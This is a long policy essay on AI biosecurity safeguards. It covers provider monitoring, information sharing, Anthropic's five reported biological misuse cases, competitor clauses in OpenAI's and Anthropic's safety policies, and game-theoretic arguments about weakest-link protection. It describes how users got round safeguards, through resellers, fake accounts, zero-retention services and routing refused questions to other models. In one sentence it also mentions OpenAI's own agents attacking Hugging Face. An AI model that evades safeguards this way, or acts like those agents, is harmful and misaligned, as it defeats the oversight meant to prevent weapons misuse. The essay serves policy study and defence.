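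Monitoring also covers only the provider's own service. A provider may not know that two accounts belong to the same person, and it has no record of what that person asks another company's model or a private copy of an open-weight model. Identity checks could link accounts to people and might deter some misuse. The Forum considers these checks experimental for AI models and says their problems include stolen identities, lost privacy and the exclusion of legitimate anonymous users.

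Outsiders know little about how well any of this works. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says that current evaluations largely test safeguards in the model and don't cover all the other layers, which include access controls and monitoring after release. It proposes a framework for judging all the layers together. This would make providers easier to compare, but each provider would still see only its own users.

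### Sharing signals between providers

Sharing signals can reveal activity that one firm would miss, and it can also make each firm's suspicions more reliable. Suppose a second provider has the same million users as the invented service, monitors them equally well and makes unrelated mistakes. Both firms would flag about eight of the ten harmful users but only one innocent user. In practice their mistakes would be related, because if a virologist's work looks suspicious to one firm, it will probably look suspicious to the other, so shared signals would help less than this calculation implies.

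The member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, they have exchanged information about weaknesses in safeguards, threats and dangerous capabilities. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biological questions that could serve either research or harm. The update doesn't include a count of misusers the firms identified this way.

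Membership clearly limits the Forum's sharing. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI are not members, although models from all three answered many of BioTIER's hazardous questions. The Forum intends to pilot sharing with other frontier AI companies.

The law may also discourage sharing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) names antitrust concerns, legal liability and contractual restrictions as barriers. It recommends a dedicated organisation for sharing security information, clearer legal protection for firms that share in good faith, and technical methods that conceal private or commercially sensitive details. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes an antitrust exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which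 lets American companies exchange information about cyber threats.

These reforms would make it easier for firms to warn each other, but if a person's requests look ordinary to every provider, no firm will have a reason to send a warning. To catch that person, firms would have to pool records of ordinary conversations, most of them from people who had done nothing wrong. That would intrude on people's privacy much more than exchanging details of a few banned accounts, and competitors would be reluctant to reveal so much about their customers.

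### Controls outside the models

Some defences work regardless of how many models a person has used. An attacker still needs physical materials, so companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Suppliers of specialised equipment can check their customers too, and governments can license automated laboratories or restrict exports of dangerous pathogens. AI developers can support these efforts by sharing what they know about threats or building better screening tools.

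Such controls add protection that a second strict chatbot doesn't. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of hazardous requests, and their refusals are unrelated. Someone who can ask both will get an answer 19% of the time, because they need only one model to fail. If they instead have to pass two unrelated checks, each of which stops 90% of attempts, they will succeed only 1% of the time. For this reason the Frontier Model Forum recommends layers of safeguards that fail independently. Differences between safeguards are a weakness, however, when an attacker needs to get past only one, because one model may answer a request that the other refuses.

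The outside controls also have gaps. DNA companies can recognise only what their databases cover, and customers can use stolen credentials or shell companies to pass identity checks. Export controls apply only to goods that cross a border, and governments find it much harder to control the transfer of expertise. When the Forum published its brief in July 2025, the law did not require DNA companies to screen orders, and some didn't. DNA synthesis therefore had a weakest-link problem too, because a customer rejected by one company could look for another that didn't screen.

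## What developers can no longer see when dangerous users leave

A DNA company that turns down a suspicious order knows that somebody placed it. Similarly, when an AI model refuses a dangerous question, a developer that monitors its service can find out who asked and do something about it. The fourth premise of the weakest-link argument, that a safeguard's only benefit is withholding help from the user, is therefore false for such a developer. The best public evidence of what this monitoring achieves in biology comes from five cases that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026.

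### What a monitored service can do besides refuse

The developer of a closed model can flag a worrying request, read the surrounding conversation and look for connected accounts. In one of the five cases, Anthropic linked a new account to a group of accounts it had already banned. A ban ends the user's access and makes them start again under another identity. The developer can also report its findings to the authorities, who can take steps it can't, such as searching a laboratory.

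If someone runs a model on their own computer, its developer gets no record of what they ask and can do none of this. CBS News notes that Anthropic could disclose its biological cases partly because its models run on a closed system it oversees. The developer of a privately run model would almost certainly not notice someone using it for dangerous work, though a colleague or a supplier still might.

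Developers don't see everything on closed models either. Some services offer zero data retention, meaning they don't store what customers write. The biology platform that sent refused questions to other companies' models used such a service to hide its customers' conversations from Anthropic. But the platform's developers also used Claude outside that service, through unofficial resellers and fake accounts, and Anthropic could see some of that work.

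### Anthropic's five biological cases

The people in all five cases were working scientists, or developers serving them, who had bypassed Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use Claude. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Users | What raised concern | Claude models | What happened to the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists | Plans to make a virus more harmful, at a military research institute | Not named | A classifier blocked a grant application, but Claude later edited some of the research output |
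| One researcher with a credible institutional background | Plans to study how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Claude helped for several weeks, mainly with clerical work |
| One customer of a reseller that served more than a dozen | Planned work with live viruses at a state-associated laboratory | Opus 5 | Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A search for new medicines that could also produce harmful compounds | Not named | Claude helped, largely without interruption |
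| A researcher in a national programme | Redesign of toxins, with instructions to describe them vaguely in progress reports | Not named | Claude helped, largely without interruption |

In the platform case, a classifier blocked the grant application. The refusal probably didn't hold the research back much, since scientists have always written their own applications, but it led Anthropic to investigate. Although its safeguards had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic looked further, partly because of the military connection, and found the platform and its dozens of users, many of them virologists.

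The New York Times headlined Volz's report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote of five blocked chats. But Claude gave substantial help in three of the cases. Anthropic says that in the two about toxins this was by design, because it built the classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic mostly stopped these users by banning them after Claude had already helped, which couldn't undo help such as a finished grant application.

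Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin cases for breaking its rules on location, so it didn't have to prove that the research was dangerous. It would have had a harder decision if a scientist in a permitted country had done the same work, because it could not tell whether the research was legitimate or harmful. It wrote that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same knowledge has legitimate and harmful uses, and it did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the firm did not know whether the military institute's research "was meant to be weaponised".

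The five cases were also unusual. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It said some had notable potential for misuse but, as Gounder points out, did not say how many.

### What outside experts made of the cases

Several experts thought the research might be legitimate. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens occur naturally in parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. The US military funds research on infectious diseases too. He said it was impossible to determine what connection, if any, the work had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to see the researchers' publications, their institution's affiliations and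 funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek article based partly on coverage in the journal Science, reports similar views. The virologist Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research said that many, if not all, of the experiments were essentially basic biology. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic but did not work on the report, warned that people may be overestimating how useful current models are for biological misuse. She still wants firms to keep publishing real incidents.

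Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, was much more alarmed. He told Volz that the report showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, which goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed.

The strongest reason for suspicion is that the users hid who they were. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson argues that conscientious scientists doing basic research don't behave this way, and complains that the experts quoted in *Science* ignored the point. Koblentz did discuss it with Gounder, saying that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme but can also mean that scientists want the best tools for their work and careers. Anthropic's restrictions make this hard to settle, because any scientist in a blocked country has to disguise their location to use Claude. The restrictions don't explain why the toxin researcher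 wanted vague progress reports, although a secrecy rule at the institution might.

If the doubters are right, Anthropic detected some biologists breaking its terms of service rather than a weapons programme. Even if the more alarming reading is correct, the cases show that monitoring gives a developer information, but not that it prevented an attack.

### Refusing or watching

Suppose a strict developer's model refuses someone who intends harm, and that person moves to a permissive model on their own computer. If the strict model had kept answering, the developer might have learned what the person was planning, who else was involved and how far they had got, but the answers would also have helped them. Police face a similar choice when they let a drug deal go ahead to find the supplier. Unlike a developer, who can't take back an explanation, they may be able to seize the drugs later.

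A case outside biology shows how much a developer can see when it only partly blocks a user. Anthropic found a group in Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. After the group's rocket test apparently failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic could therefore learn about a weapons test in northern Yemen from the group's conversations, but only because Claude had been helping to build the weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it has evidence that the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude. If the group carried on with those tools, Anthropic would no longer see the work.

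Refusing a request at once gives the user the least help, and the firm still has a record of the request. If the user then leaves, the firm can't see their later requests, which may reveal more. Some people keep using the service for other tasks after a refusal, so the firm can still see those requests.

A firm could instead give limited answers while it investigates. For example, the model might help with harmless parts of a project but withhold anything that would advance the dangerous part. No developer in these cases describes doing this on purpose, but something like it happened by accident with the researcher studying the animal virus. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic learned what experiments the researcher was planning and that the research group probably had physical access to the virus. It estimated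 that the models gave the researcher limited help.

The trade may be worse than it sounds, because Anthropic was judging the usefulness of its own model's answers, and did so afterwards. A firm that deliberately gave limited answers would have to know in advance which information mattered to that particular user. Its mistakes would also be worse than ordinary safeguard failures, because it would have chosen to keep helping someone it already suspected.

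Banning the user and referring the case to the authorities stops the help and gives the evidence to people with more power to act. How well this works depends on where the user is. Police could question a lone novice in a country that cooperates with the developer's government, and might stop an attack. They could do little about a scientist at another country's military institute, so a referral there mostly gives intelligence agencies a lead. A ban without a referral seems the worst choice for a user the firm seriously suspects, because it warns the person, ends the firm's view of that account and leaves nobody to follow up.

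Vetted access avoids part of the dilemma, because the developer knows who its users are before it helps them. Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had developed such a programme with the US government for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model and would soon open enrolment to scientists. A person planning an attack is unlikely to apply. But if most scientists who need sensitive help joined, the hazardous questions left on the general service would come from a smaller group, and investigators could examine each question more carefully.

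### Privacy, false accusations and private police

Monitoring requires a firm to store people's conversations and let staff read some of them. Anthropic says it needs at least basic data retention to identify misuse. Nearly all the users whose conversations it stores have done nothing wrong, and some, such as hospitals that handle patients' details or laboratories with unpublished results, have good reasons to want no record.

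Better classifiers reduce the intrusion. According to Park, who covers AI for the trade site Forkast, Anthropic updated the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 so that they interrupted about 85% fewer harmless questions. If staff review flagged conversations, fewer false alarms mean they read fewer from innocent people and have more time for suspicious ones.

In the earlier example of a service with a million users, monitoring flagged nine harmful users and about 1,000 innocent ones. Refusing their questions would deny those 1,000 innocent people an answer, but reporting everyone flagged would make them suspects in a biological weapons investigation. A firm should therefore want much stronger evidence to report a user than to refuse a question, but most of what Koblentz would look for, such as funding and institutional links, may never appear in a conversation with a chatbot.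 Anthropic withheld the scientists' names because publishing them could expose the scientists to harm.

Some critics object to private companies making these decisions at all. In Dnews, David Gillum of Arizona State University asks how much power technology firms should have to decide which research AI may support. Andersen says from experience that Claude may block even a routine comparison of two virus genomes. Wain-Hobson replies that academics would not necessarily decide better, since many have defended experiments he considers extremely dangerous.

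Governments have good reason to set the rules, and people on different sides of the argument support this. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases. But in remarks quoted by Gounder, he told his readers that these efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks. US Representative Greg Casar similarly complained to Common Dreams about relying on AI corporations to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. Lentzos and Koblentz both want some government regulation of who can use powerful models for biology. Public rules could set a common standard of evidence and give a wrongly banned scientist somewhere to appeal, though the risk of false accusations would remain.

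Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because the value of monitoring is one of the better arguments for the closed models it sells.

### When lost visibility outweighs the help withheld

A small calculation shows what the choice between refusing and watching depends on. Let q be the chance that an attacker succeeds if nobody intervenes, and v the chance that someone stops them because of what the firm saw. The remaining risk is then:

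q × (1 − v)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker with the strict firm's full help succeeds 3% of the time, and that a permissive model is equally good and takes no effort to reach. Then q is 3% whether or not the firm refuses, and refusal withholds nothing, as the futility claim holds. But if refused requests lead someone to stop one attacker in five, v is 20% and the firm's safeguards lower the risk to 2.4% without reducing anyone's access to help.

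Watching is better than refusing only if it raises v enough to offset the extra help. The table holds v at 20% after a refusal and q at 3% with the firm's full help, and shows how high v must be for watching to do as well as refusing.

| What happens after a refusal | q after refusal | Remaining risk after refusal | v that watching would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves to a much weaker model | 1% | 0.8% | 73% |
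| Everyone moves to a model nearly as good | 2.8% | 2.24% | 25% |
| 60% give up, and the rest move to a model nearly as good | 1.12% | 0.90% | 70% |

The 70% is probably too high, because people who give up after one refusal would seldom finish a project that takes months, even with help. Still, losing sight of dangerous users does more harm than refusing them prevents when the permissive model is nearly as good, few people would give up after a refusal, and monitoring users makes it noticeably more likely that someone stops the attacker. Permissive models already come close to the leading ones on written virology questions, so the first condition is at least partly met for that kind of help, and determined users are unlikely to give up.

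It is much more doubtful that monitoring would stop more attackers. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated people, while more capable people make their work look harmless. Monitoring may therefore be best at catching those least likely to succeed. Until someone shows otherwise, refusing a request and then investigating looks safer than answering it in order to monitor the user.

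Developers could collect better evidence with fairly little effort. They could count how many accounts stop being used after a biological refusal, how many continue with other work and how many return under a new name. They could also test how much the later conversations add by giving one team of investigators only the first flagged request from an old case and another team the whole history. If both teams reached the same conclusion, the firm would lose little by refusing at once. The authorities would have to supply the rest, including how many referrals led to a real threat and how many to an innocent scientist. For people who moved to a private model, the only records may be on their own computers, so investigators who arrest a would-be attacker should check which models the person used and whether another model had refused them first.

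## How developers respond to less careful competitors

A developer can refuse to help a dangerous user, and even report them, but it can't control a competitor's model that would help. Several large developers' safety policies describe how the developer may respond to such a model, and some would let it relax its own safeguards.

### Promises that depend on other firms

The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers models that could help cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also:

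- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a rival at 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and whether OpenAI can meet it depends on how good the rival's model is. In the earlier example, removing the safeguards from model A raises the user's uplift from 30 to 60 if the permissive model B is much weaker, but only from 48 to 60 if B is nearly as good. OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase would be meaningful.

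Fortune reported in April 2025 that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Critics focused on the statement in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the new version, that the firm "may adjust" its requirements. The announcement listed the conditions for doing so immediately after this statement.

Another passage in the framework has no such conditions. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk that other firms' models already pose and any public evidence of how well those firms safeguard them. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence the group's decision without OpenAI announcing anything.

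OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release can't make the model look harmless. But it does consider competitors' later releases when deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI may change or remove the clause. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the highest level for cybersecurity.

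In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that some protections are much less valuable to society if other developers don't adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they did. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, reserved the most serious risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched what others already offered might not qualify.

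### Anthropic's change of policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, regardless of what other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by arguing that if a careful firm paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful firm would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

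Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry but can't promise to take alone. In biology, how much the two sets differ depends on the attacker.

Some models could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections for these models whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers, vetted access and payments to people who find ways around the safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet its own industry recommendation for these models but does not guarantee that it will.

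A more advanced model might replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic would extend its current protections to more uses of such a model, but it recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, under which even a well-resourced team would be unlikely to bypass the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard itself unless it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

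Anthropic's policy on novices, the attackers whom safeguards are most likely to stop, does not depend on whether competitors are permissive. OpenAI's competitor clause says it may relax its strict standard if a rival is lax, while Anthropic's promises to do more than it would alone if its rivals are careful. To make that promise, Anthropic first had to lower its unconditional commitments.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher danger threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out that Anthropic had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He accepted that the firm was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise.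 In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

Firms can also be stricter than their clauses require. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, that it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is a weak test of the competitor clause, because OpenAI was responding to its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. A permissive rival gives a determined user another model to use, but it doesn't make an attack by OpenAI's own agents less harmful.

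### Why OpenAI released gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights. Because anyone could retrain them, OpenAI tested the worst case by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, then comparing it with other models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes this work.

The worst-case version performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological danger. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

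Only the comparison between gpt-oss and other open-weight models depends on what competitors had done, since o3 is OpenAI's own model. If gpt-oss had been above the "High" threshold, the case for release would have depended entirely on how little it added to what rival models could already do, which would have been a much weaker argument.

Falling short of o3 isn't completely reassuring either. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on US policy towards open-weight models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory protocols, but that such scores had not yet translated cleanly into start-to-finish guidance for making a weapon. OpenAI also accepts in its framework that any single test gives only a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model, because methods improve. This is a bigger problem for gpt-oss than for o3 because OpenAI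 can't withdraw weights it has released.

Still, it is reasonable to ask for a comparison with other open-weight models. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, researchers and small firms would have lost a useful model, while an attacker could have downloaded one that was almost as good. This is the main argument for judging marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024. Without the comparison, people may blame a new model for help that was already easy to get and give up benefits for almost no extra safety.

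### Small steps that add up

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that gpt-oss might add a little to biological capabilities, and the next developer can then treat gpt-oss as part of the baseline. If five developers release open-weight models one after another, and each raises the risk of an attack by 5% over the level just before its release, the risk ends up about 28% higher than it was before the first release.

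| Release | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 5% | 27.6% |

Together the five developers have raised the risk by more than a quarter, and fifteen such releases would more than double it. The increases compound like this only if each model gives attackers something the earlier ones didn't. If the five models were equally good and attackers needed only one, the total increase would be about 5%.

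Small improvements are also hard to detect. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions, so an improvement from 50% to 52.5% means about eight more correct answers. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much by chance. If five developers in turn raised the score by the same proportion, each could report no clear improvement over the previous model, yet the score would rise from 50% to about 64%. Comparing the fifth model with the one before the first would make the increase obvious.

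Measuring each model against a fixed starting point, as well as against its predecessor, reveals the total increase but leaves the difficult question of who should stop. Suppose governments or firms decide that a 20% increase is too much. The fourth release would take the total from 15.8% to 21.6%, so the fourth developer would have to hold back. That developer could fairly reply that the first three caused most of the increase and that withholding its model would prevent only the last step. Each earlier developer could have said much the same about its own small step. A limit on the total therefore works best if developers agree on it, or a government imposes it, before the first release.

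### Why strict and lax standards can both last

A firm deciding how strict to be also has to guess what its rivals will do. In a simple example, two firms have equally good models. Strict safeguards reduce a firm's payoff by 4, through spending and lost customers, and each firm values protection from biological attacks at 10. As in Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, the protection exists only if both firms are strict. The table shows what one firm gains or loses.

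| | The rival is strict | The rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is strict | 6 | −4 |
| The firm is lax | 0 | 0 |

If the rival is strict, the firm does best by being strict too, and gets 6 instead of nothing. If the rival is lax, the firm does best by being lax, because strict safeguards would leave it 4 worse off and achieve nothing. Once both firms make the same choice, neither gains by changing alone. Both prefer the strict outcome, but they can easily get stuck in the lax one.

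With these numbers, the firm does better by being strict if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to be strict. This condition becomes much harder to meet as the number of firms grows. SecureBio's panel included models from ten developers. Suppose one developer thinks that each of the other nine is 90% likely to be strict, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all nine are strict is about 39%, so the firm would choose to be lax even though it trusts each of its rivals.

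A conditional promise like Anthropic's can help. A firm that says it will be strict if the others are doesn't risk losing the 4 for nothing, and it gives the others a reason to join. But if every firm makes only conditional promises, they may all wait for someone else to begin. Firms also need a way to check that the others have kept their word.

The game understates a firm's incentive to stay strict when its model is better than its competitor's, because its safeguards then provide some protection by themselves. In the earlier example, safeguards on both A and B cut the user's uplift by 55. When B is much weaker, safeguards on A alone cut it by 30. That would be worth about 5.5 on the scale of the game, more than the cost of 4, so A's developer would stay strict whatever B's developer did. When B is nearly as good, safeguards on A alone cut uplift by only 12, worth about 2.2, and A's developer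 would have little reason to stay strict if B's developer did not. As permissive models catch up, firms that used to be strict out of self-interest may therefore start to depend on one another to stay strict.

In another respect, the game is too optimistic, because it assumes that a lax firm takes no business from a strict one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI argues that a developer holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors. If a lax firm gained more than 6 in sales while its rival was strict, it would do better by staying lax, and even two careful firms couldn't rely on each other.

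The gain is probably smaller for biological safeguards, because few paying customers want help with weapons. Quite a few do want help with ordinary biology, and the strictest models in SecureBio's test refused some of those requests as well. A firm that learned to refuse dangerous questions while still helping legitimate scientists would lose fewer customers to a lax competitor, so it would have less reason to relax its safeguards.

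### Helping the laxest developer

Under the weakest-link rule, a strict firm may achieve more by improving a competitor's safeguards than its own. In the earlier example, once A was strict, tightening its safeguards further barely reduced the user's uplift, while safeguards on B cut it by 25. A's developer would therefore do better to lend any spare engineers to B's developer.

Lending engineers to a competitor may be unrealistic, but a firm could share its classifiers, its test questions or what it has learned about how safeguards fail. Outside groups can help too. For example, Marshall and colleagues, who want developers to adopt a common minimum standard, let them test models on BioTIER before release.

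In the game, if such help cut the cost of strict safeguards from 4 to 1, the confidence a firm needs that all the others will be strict would fall from 40% to 10%. The firm that was 39% confident in its nine rivals would then choose to be strict.

But helping the laxest developer improve its safeguards has limited benefit if others are almost as lax. Suppose three firms' safeguards score 20, 22 and 90. Raising the lowest score from 20 to 40 raises the minimum only to 22, and attackers will move to the firm with that score. Permissive models were common in SecureBio's tests, so a strict firm that wanted to raise the minimum by much would have to help many competitors.

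Help also fails if the laxest developer cares little about the outcome. Suppose it values protection from biological attacks at 0.5 instead of 10. Strict safeguards would still not be worth a cost of 1 to it, even if every other firm were strict. Someone would have to change its incentives. Business customers could insist on better safeguards, or a government could fine it. Competitors could also pay the firm to be strict, but this would encourage others to be lax until they were paid too.

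The weakest link may be someone who deliberately removes the refusals from an open-weight model and publishes the result, rather than a developer. Such people would not use a free classifier, so it makes more sense to help the original developer filter its training data.

Chinese developers dominate open-weight AI, but besides the danger of a pandemic, China's government has its own reasons to worry about models that nobody can control. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* points out that a state with the world's most sophisticated internet censorship has become the leading source of AI models that get around it.

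The essay suggests four broad kinds of action the United States could take if persuasion fails. Three would apply only if the government concluded, for example after standardised tests, that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk. The preferred outcome in the essay is that developers make the safeguards on open-weight models robust enough that none of these actions is needed.

### Proposals for a common minimum

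It is hard to ask every developer to meet a minimum standard when no one has agreed on one. The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that its members' safety policies listed general safeguards, such as refusal training and monitoring, without specifying which ones suit biological risks. The Forum didn't recommend a best combination either, because researchers were still studying how well the methods worked. The lack of an agreed standard is also a problem for OpenAI's competitor clause, since OpenAI would have to show that a rival lacked "comparable" safeguards and that its own were "more protective".

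Sudarshan and Righetti addressed this problem in the common standard they proposed for GovAI in June 2026. Their seven recommendations ask developers to:

- report results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk and including how often the safeguards block harmless questions;
- report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do when they succeed;
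- assess each major way of offering a model separately, since a chatbot and a programming interface may have different protections;
- specify how safeguards will get stronger as uplift increases;
- explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings;
- set up trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science;
- add other oversight if they relax restrictions for those researchers.

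They also sketch how evaluators could combine the results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a model's protections are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. A firm could then promise to stay a level above its least careful competitor, and outsiders could check whether it kept that promise.

The levels would need careful design, because a single overall grade could hide that a service stops novices well but experts badly. A common method of measurement also doesn't require good results, so a developer could publish a poor one and do nothing more. The standard would work mainly by giving customers, governments and other firms something specific to demand.

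*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which Righetti also co-wrote, proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The American security organisation NTI and Concordia AI have since started a working group to agree on terms and a minimum for reporting biological tests across countries. Shared standards matter to competitor clauses because a firm has to show that its rival's model is capable as well as permissive. If two developers test their models differently, one model may look more dangerous only because its developer tested it more thoroughly.

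Public refusal trackers put more direct pressure on developers. Marshall and colleagues have set up one that tracks how often leading models refuse hazardous questions and answer harmless ones. A tracker can show when a developer has improved, which a single published table can't.

An attacker can use the same list that embarrasses a permissive developer to find out which model to try. This probably makes little difference to a determined user, who could find out by putting a question to a few models. It might help an impulsive person who wouldn't otherwise have looked. The people who run a tracker can reduce this risk by publishing only overall scores and not which subjects each model answers questions about.

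Trackers and reporting standards still rely on firms that want to look responsible. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to its Mythos model so that they could repair weaknesses before a wider release. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes this as a success, but one that happened only because a single company chose to act responsibly.

The strict firms are asking for rules that would bind their competitors. In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards to solve collective action problems and said the discussions should cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI later proposed shared limits under which developers would show that their safeguards are adequate before going beyond each agreed level of capability. But it did not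 specify the exact level, and it wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, which would not directly raise the minimum safeguards against biological misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, arguing that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

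Such rules would also suit OpenAI and Anthropic commercially, since both already pay for safeguards that some of their competitors do without. That is a reason to check who would have to comply, though not a reason to reject the rules. Anthropic recommends that independent bodies decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and that these bodies try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. If exemptions depended on company size, a small developer with a capable and permissive model could fall outside the rules, and determined users could switch to that model.

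## Whether strict safeguards at one firm are futile

The futility claim is most persuasive when people have already downloaded a permissive model that is good enough for the task. Someone prepared to spend months in a laboratory to kill people will surely spend a few days learning to run such a model. A strict firm's refusals then affect almost only scientists, students and curious people, and the firm could stop refusing without making anyone less safe.

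Few people who write about biosecurity call strict safeguards at one firm futile. SecureBio comes close when it remarks that the most robust safeguards "offer little practical security", but this applies only if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. SecureBio seems to think they nearly are, since it estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that the detection of misuse "has gone out the window" now that good models can run on local hardware, and that guardrails can no longer be enforced. The bluntest version comes second-hand from Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which summarizes the view of many open-source advocates that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading "would be draconian and wouldn't even work, so we shouldn't do it".

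Neither SecureBio nor the Arms Control Association recommends giving up, and neither does Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. SecureBio wants developers everywhere to get better at separating dangerous questions from harmless ones. The Arms Control Association concludes that controls modelled on nuclear inspections are "no longer sufficient", which is a much weaker claim than that they are useless. Toner replies to the open-source advocates that their argument does not address the danger itself.

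### No effect, a smaller effect, or not enough

People who call one firm's safeguards futile may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The risk is the same with the safeguards as without them | Refused users do just as well with a permissive model, hardly anyone gives up, and investigating flagged requests never stops anyone |
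| A smaller effect | The safeguards lower the risk, but by less than they would if no permissive model existed | The strict firm's model gives noticeably more help than the best permissive one, or some refused users give up |
| Necessary but not sufficient | The risk stays high without the safeguards, but they can't make it low by themselves | Dropping them would undo much of the good that other firms' safeguards do, and a lot of risk remains while they are in place |

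The claim that strict safeguards at one firm have no effect is the hardest to support, because it fails if any part of its evidence is missing. No trial has tested whether novices get equally far with the best permissive model and the best closed one, and the leading models probably still have an advantage on long design tasks. Monitoring has also found suspicious accounts, although nobody has shown that this prevented an attack.

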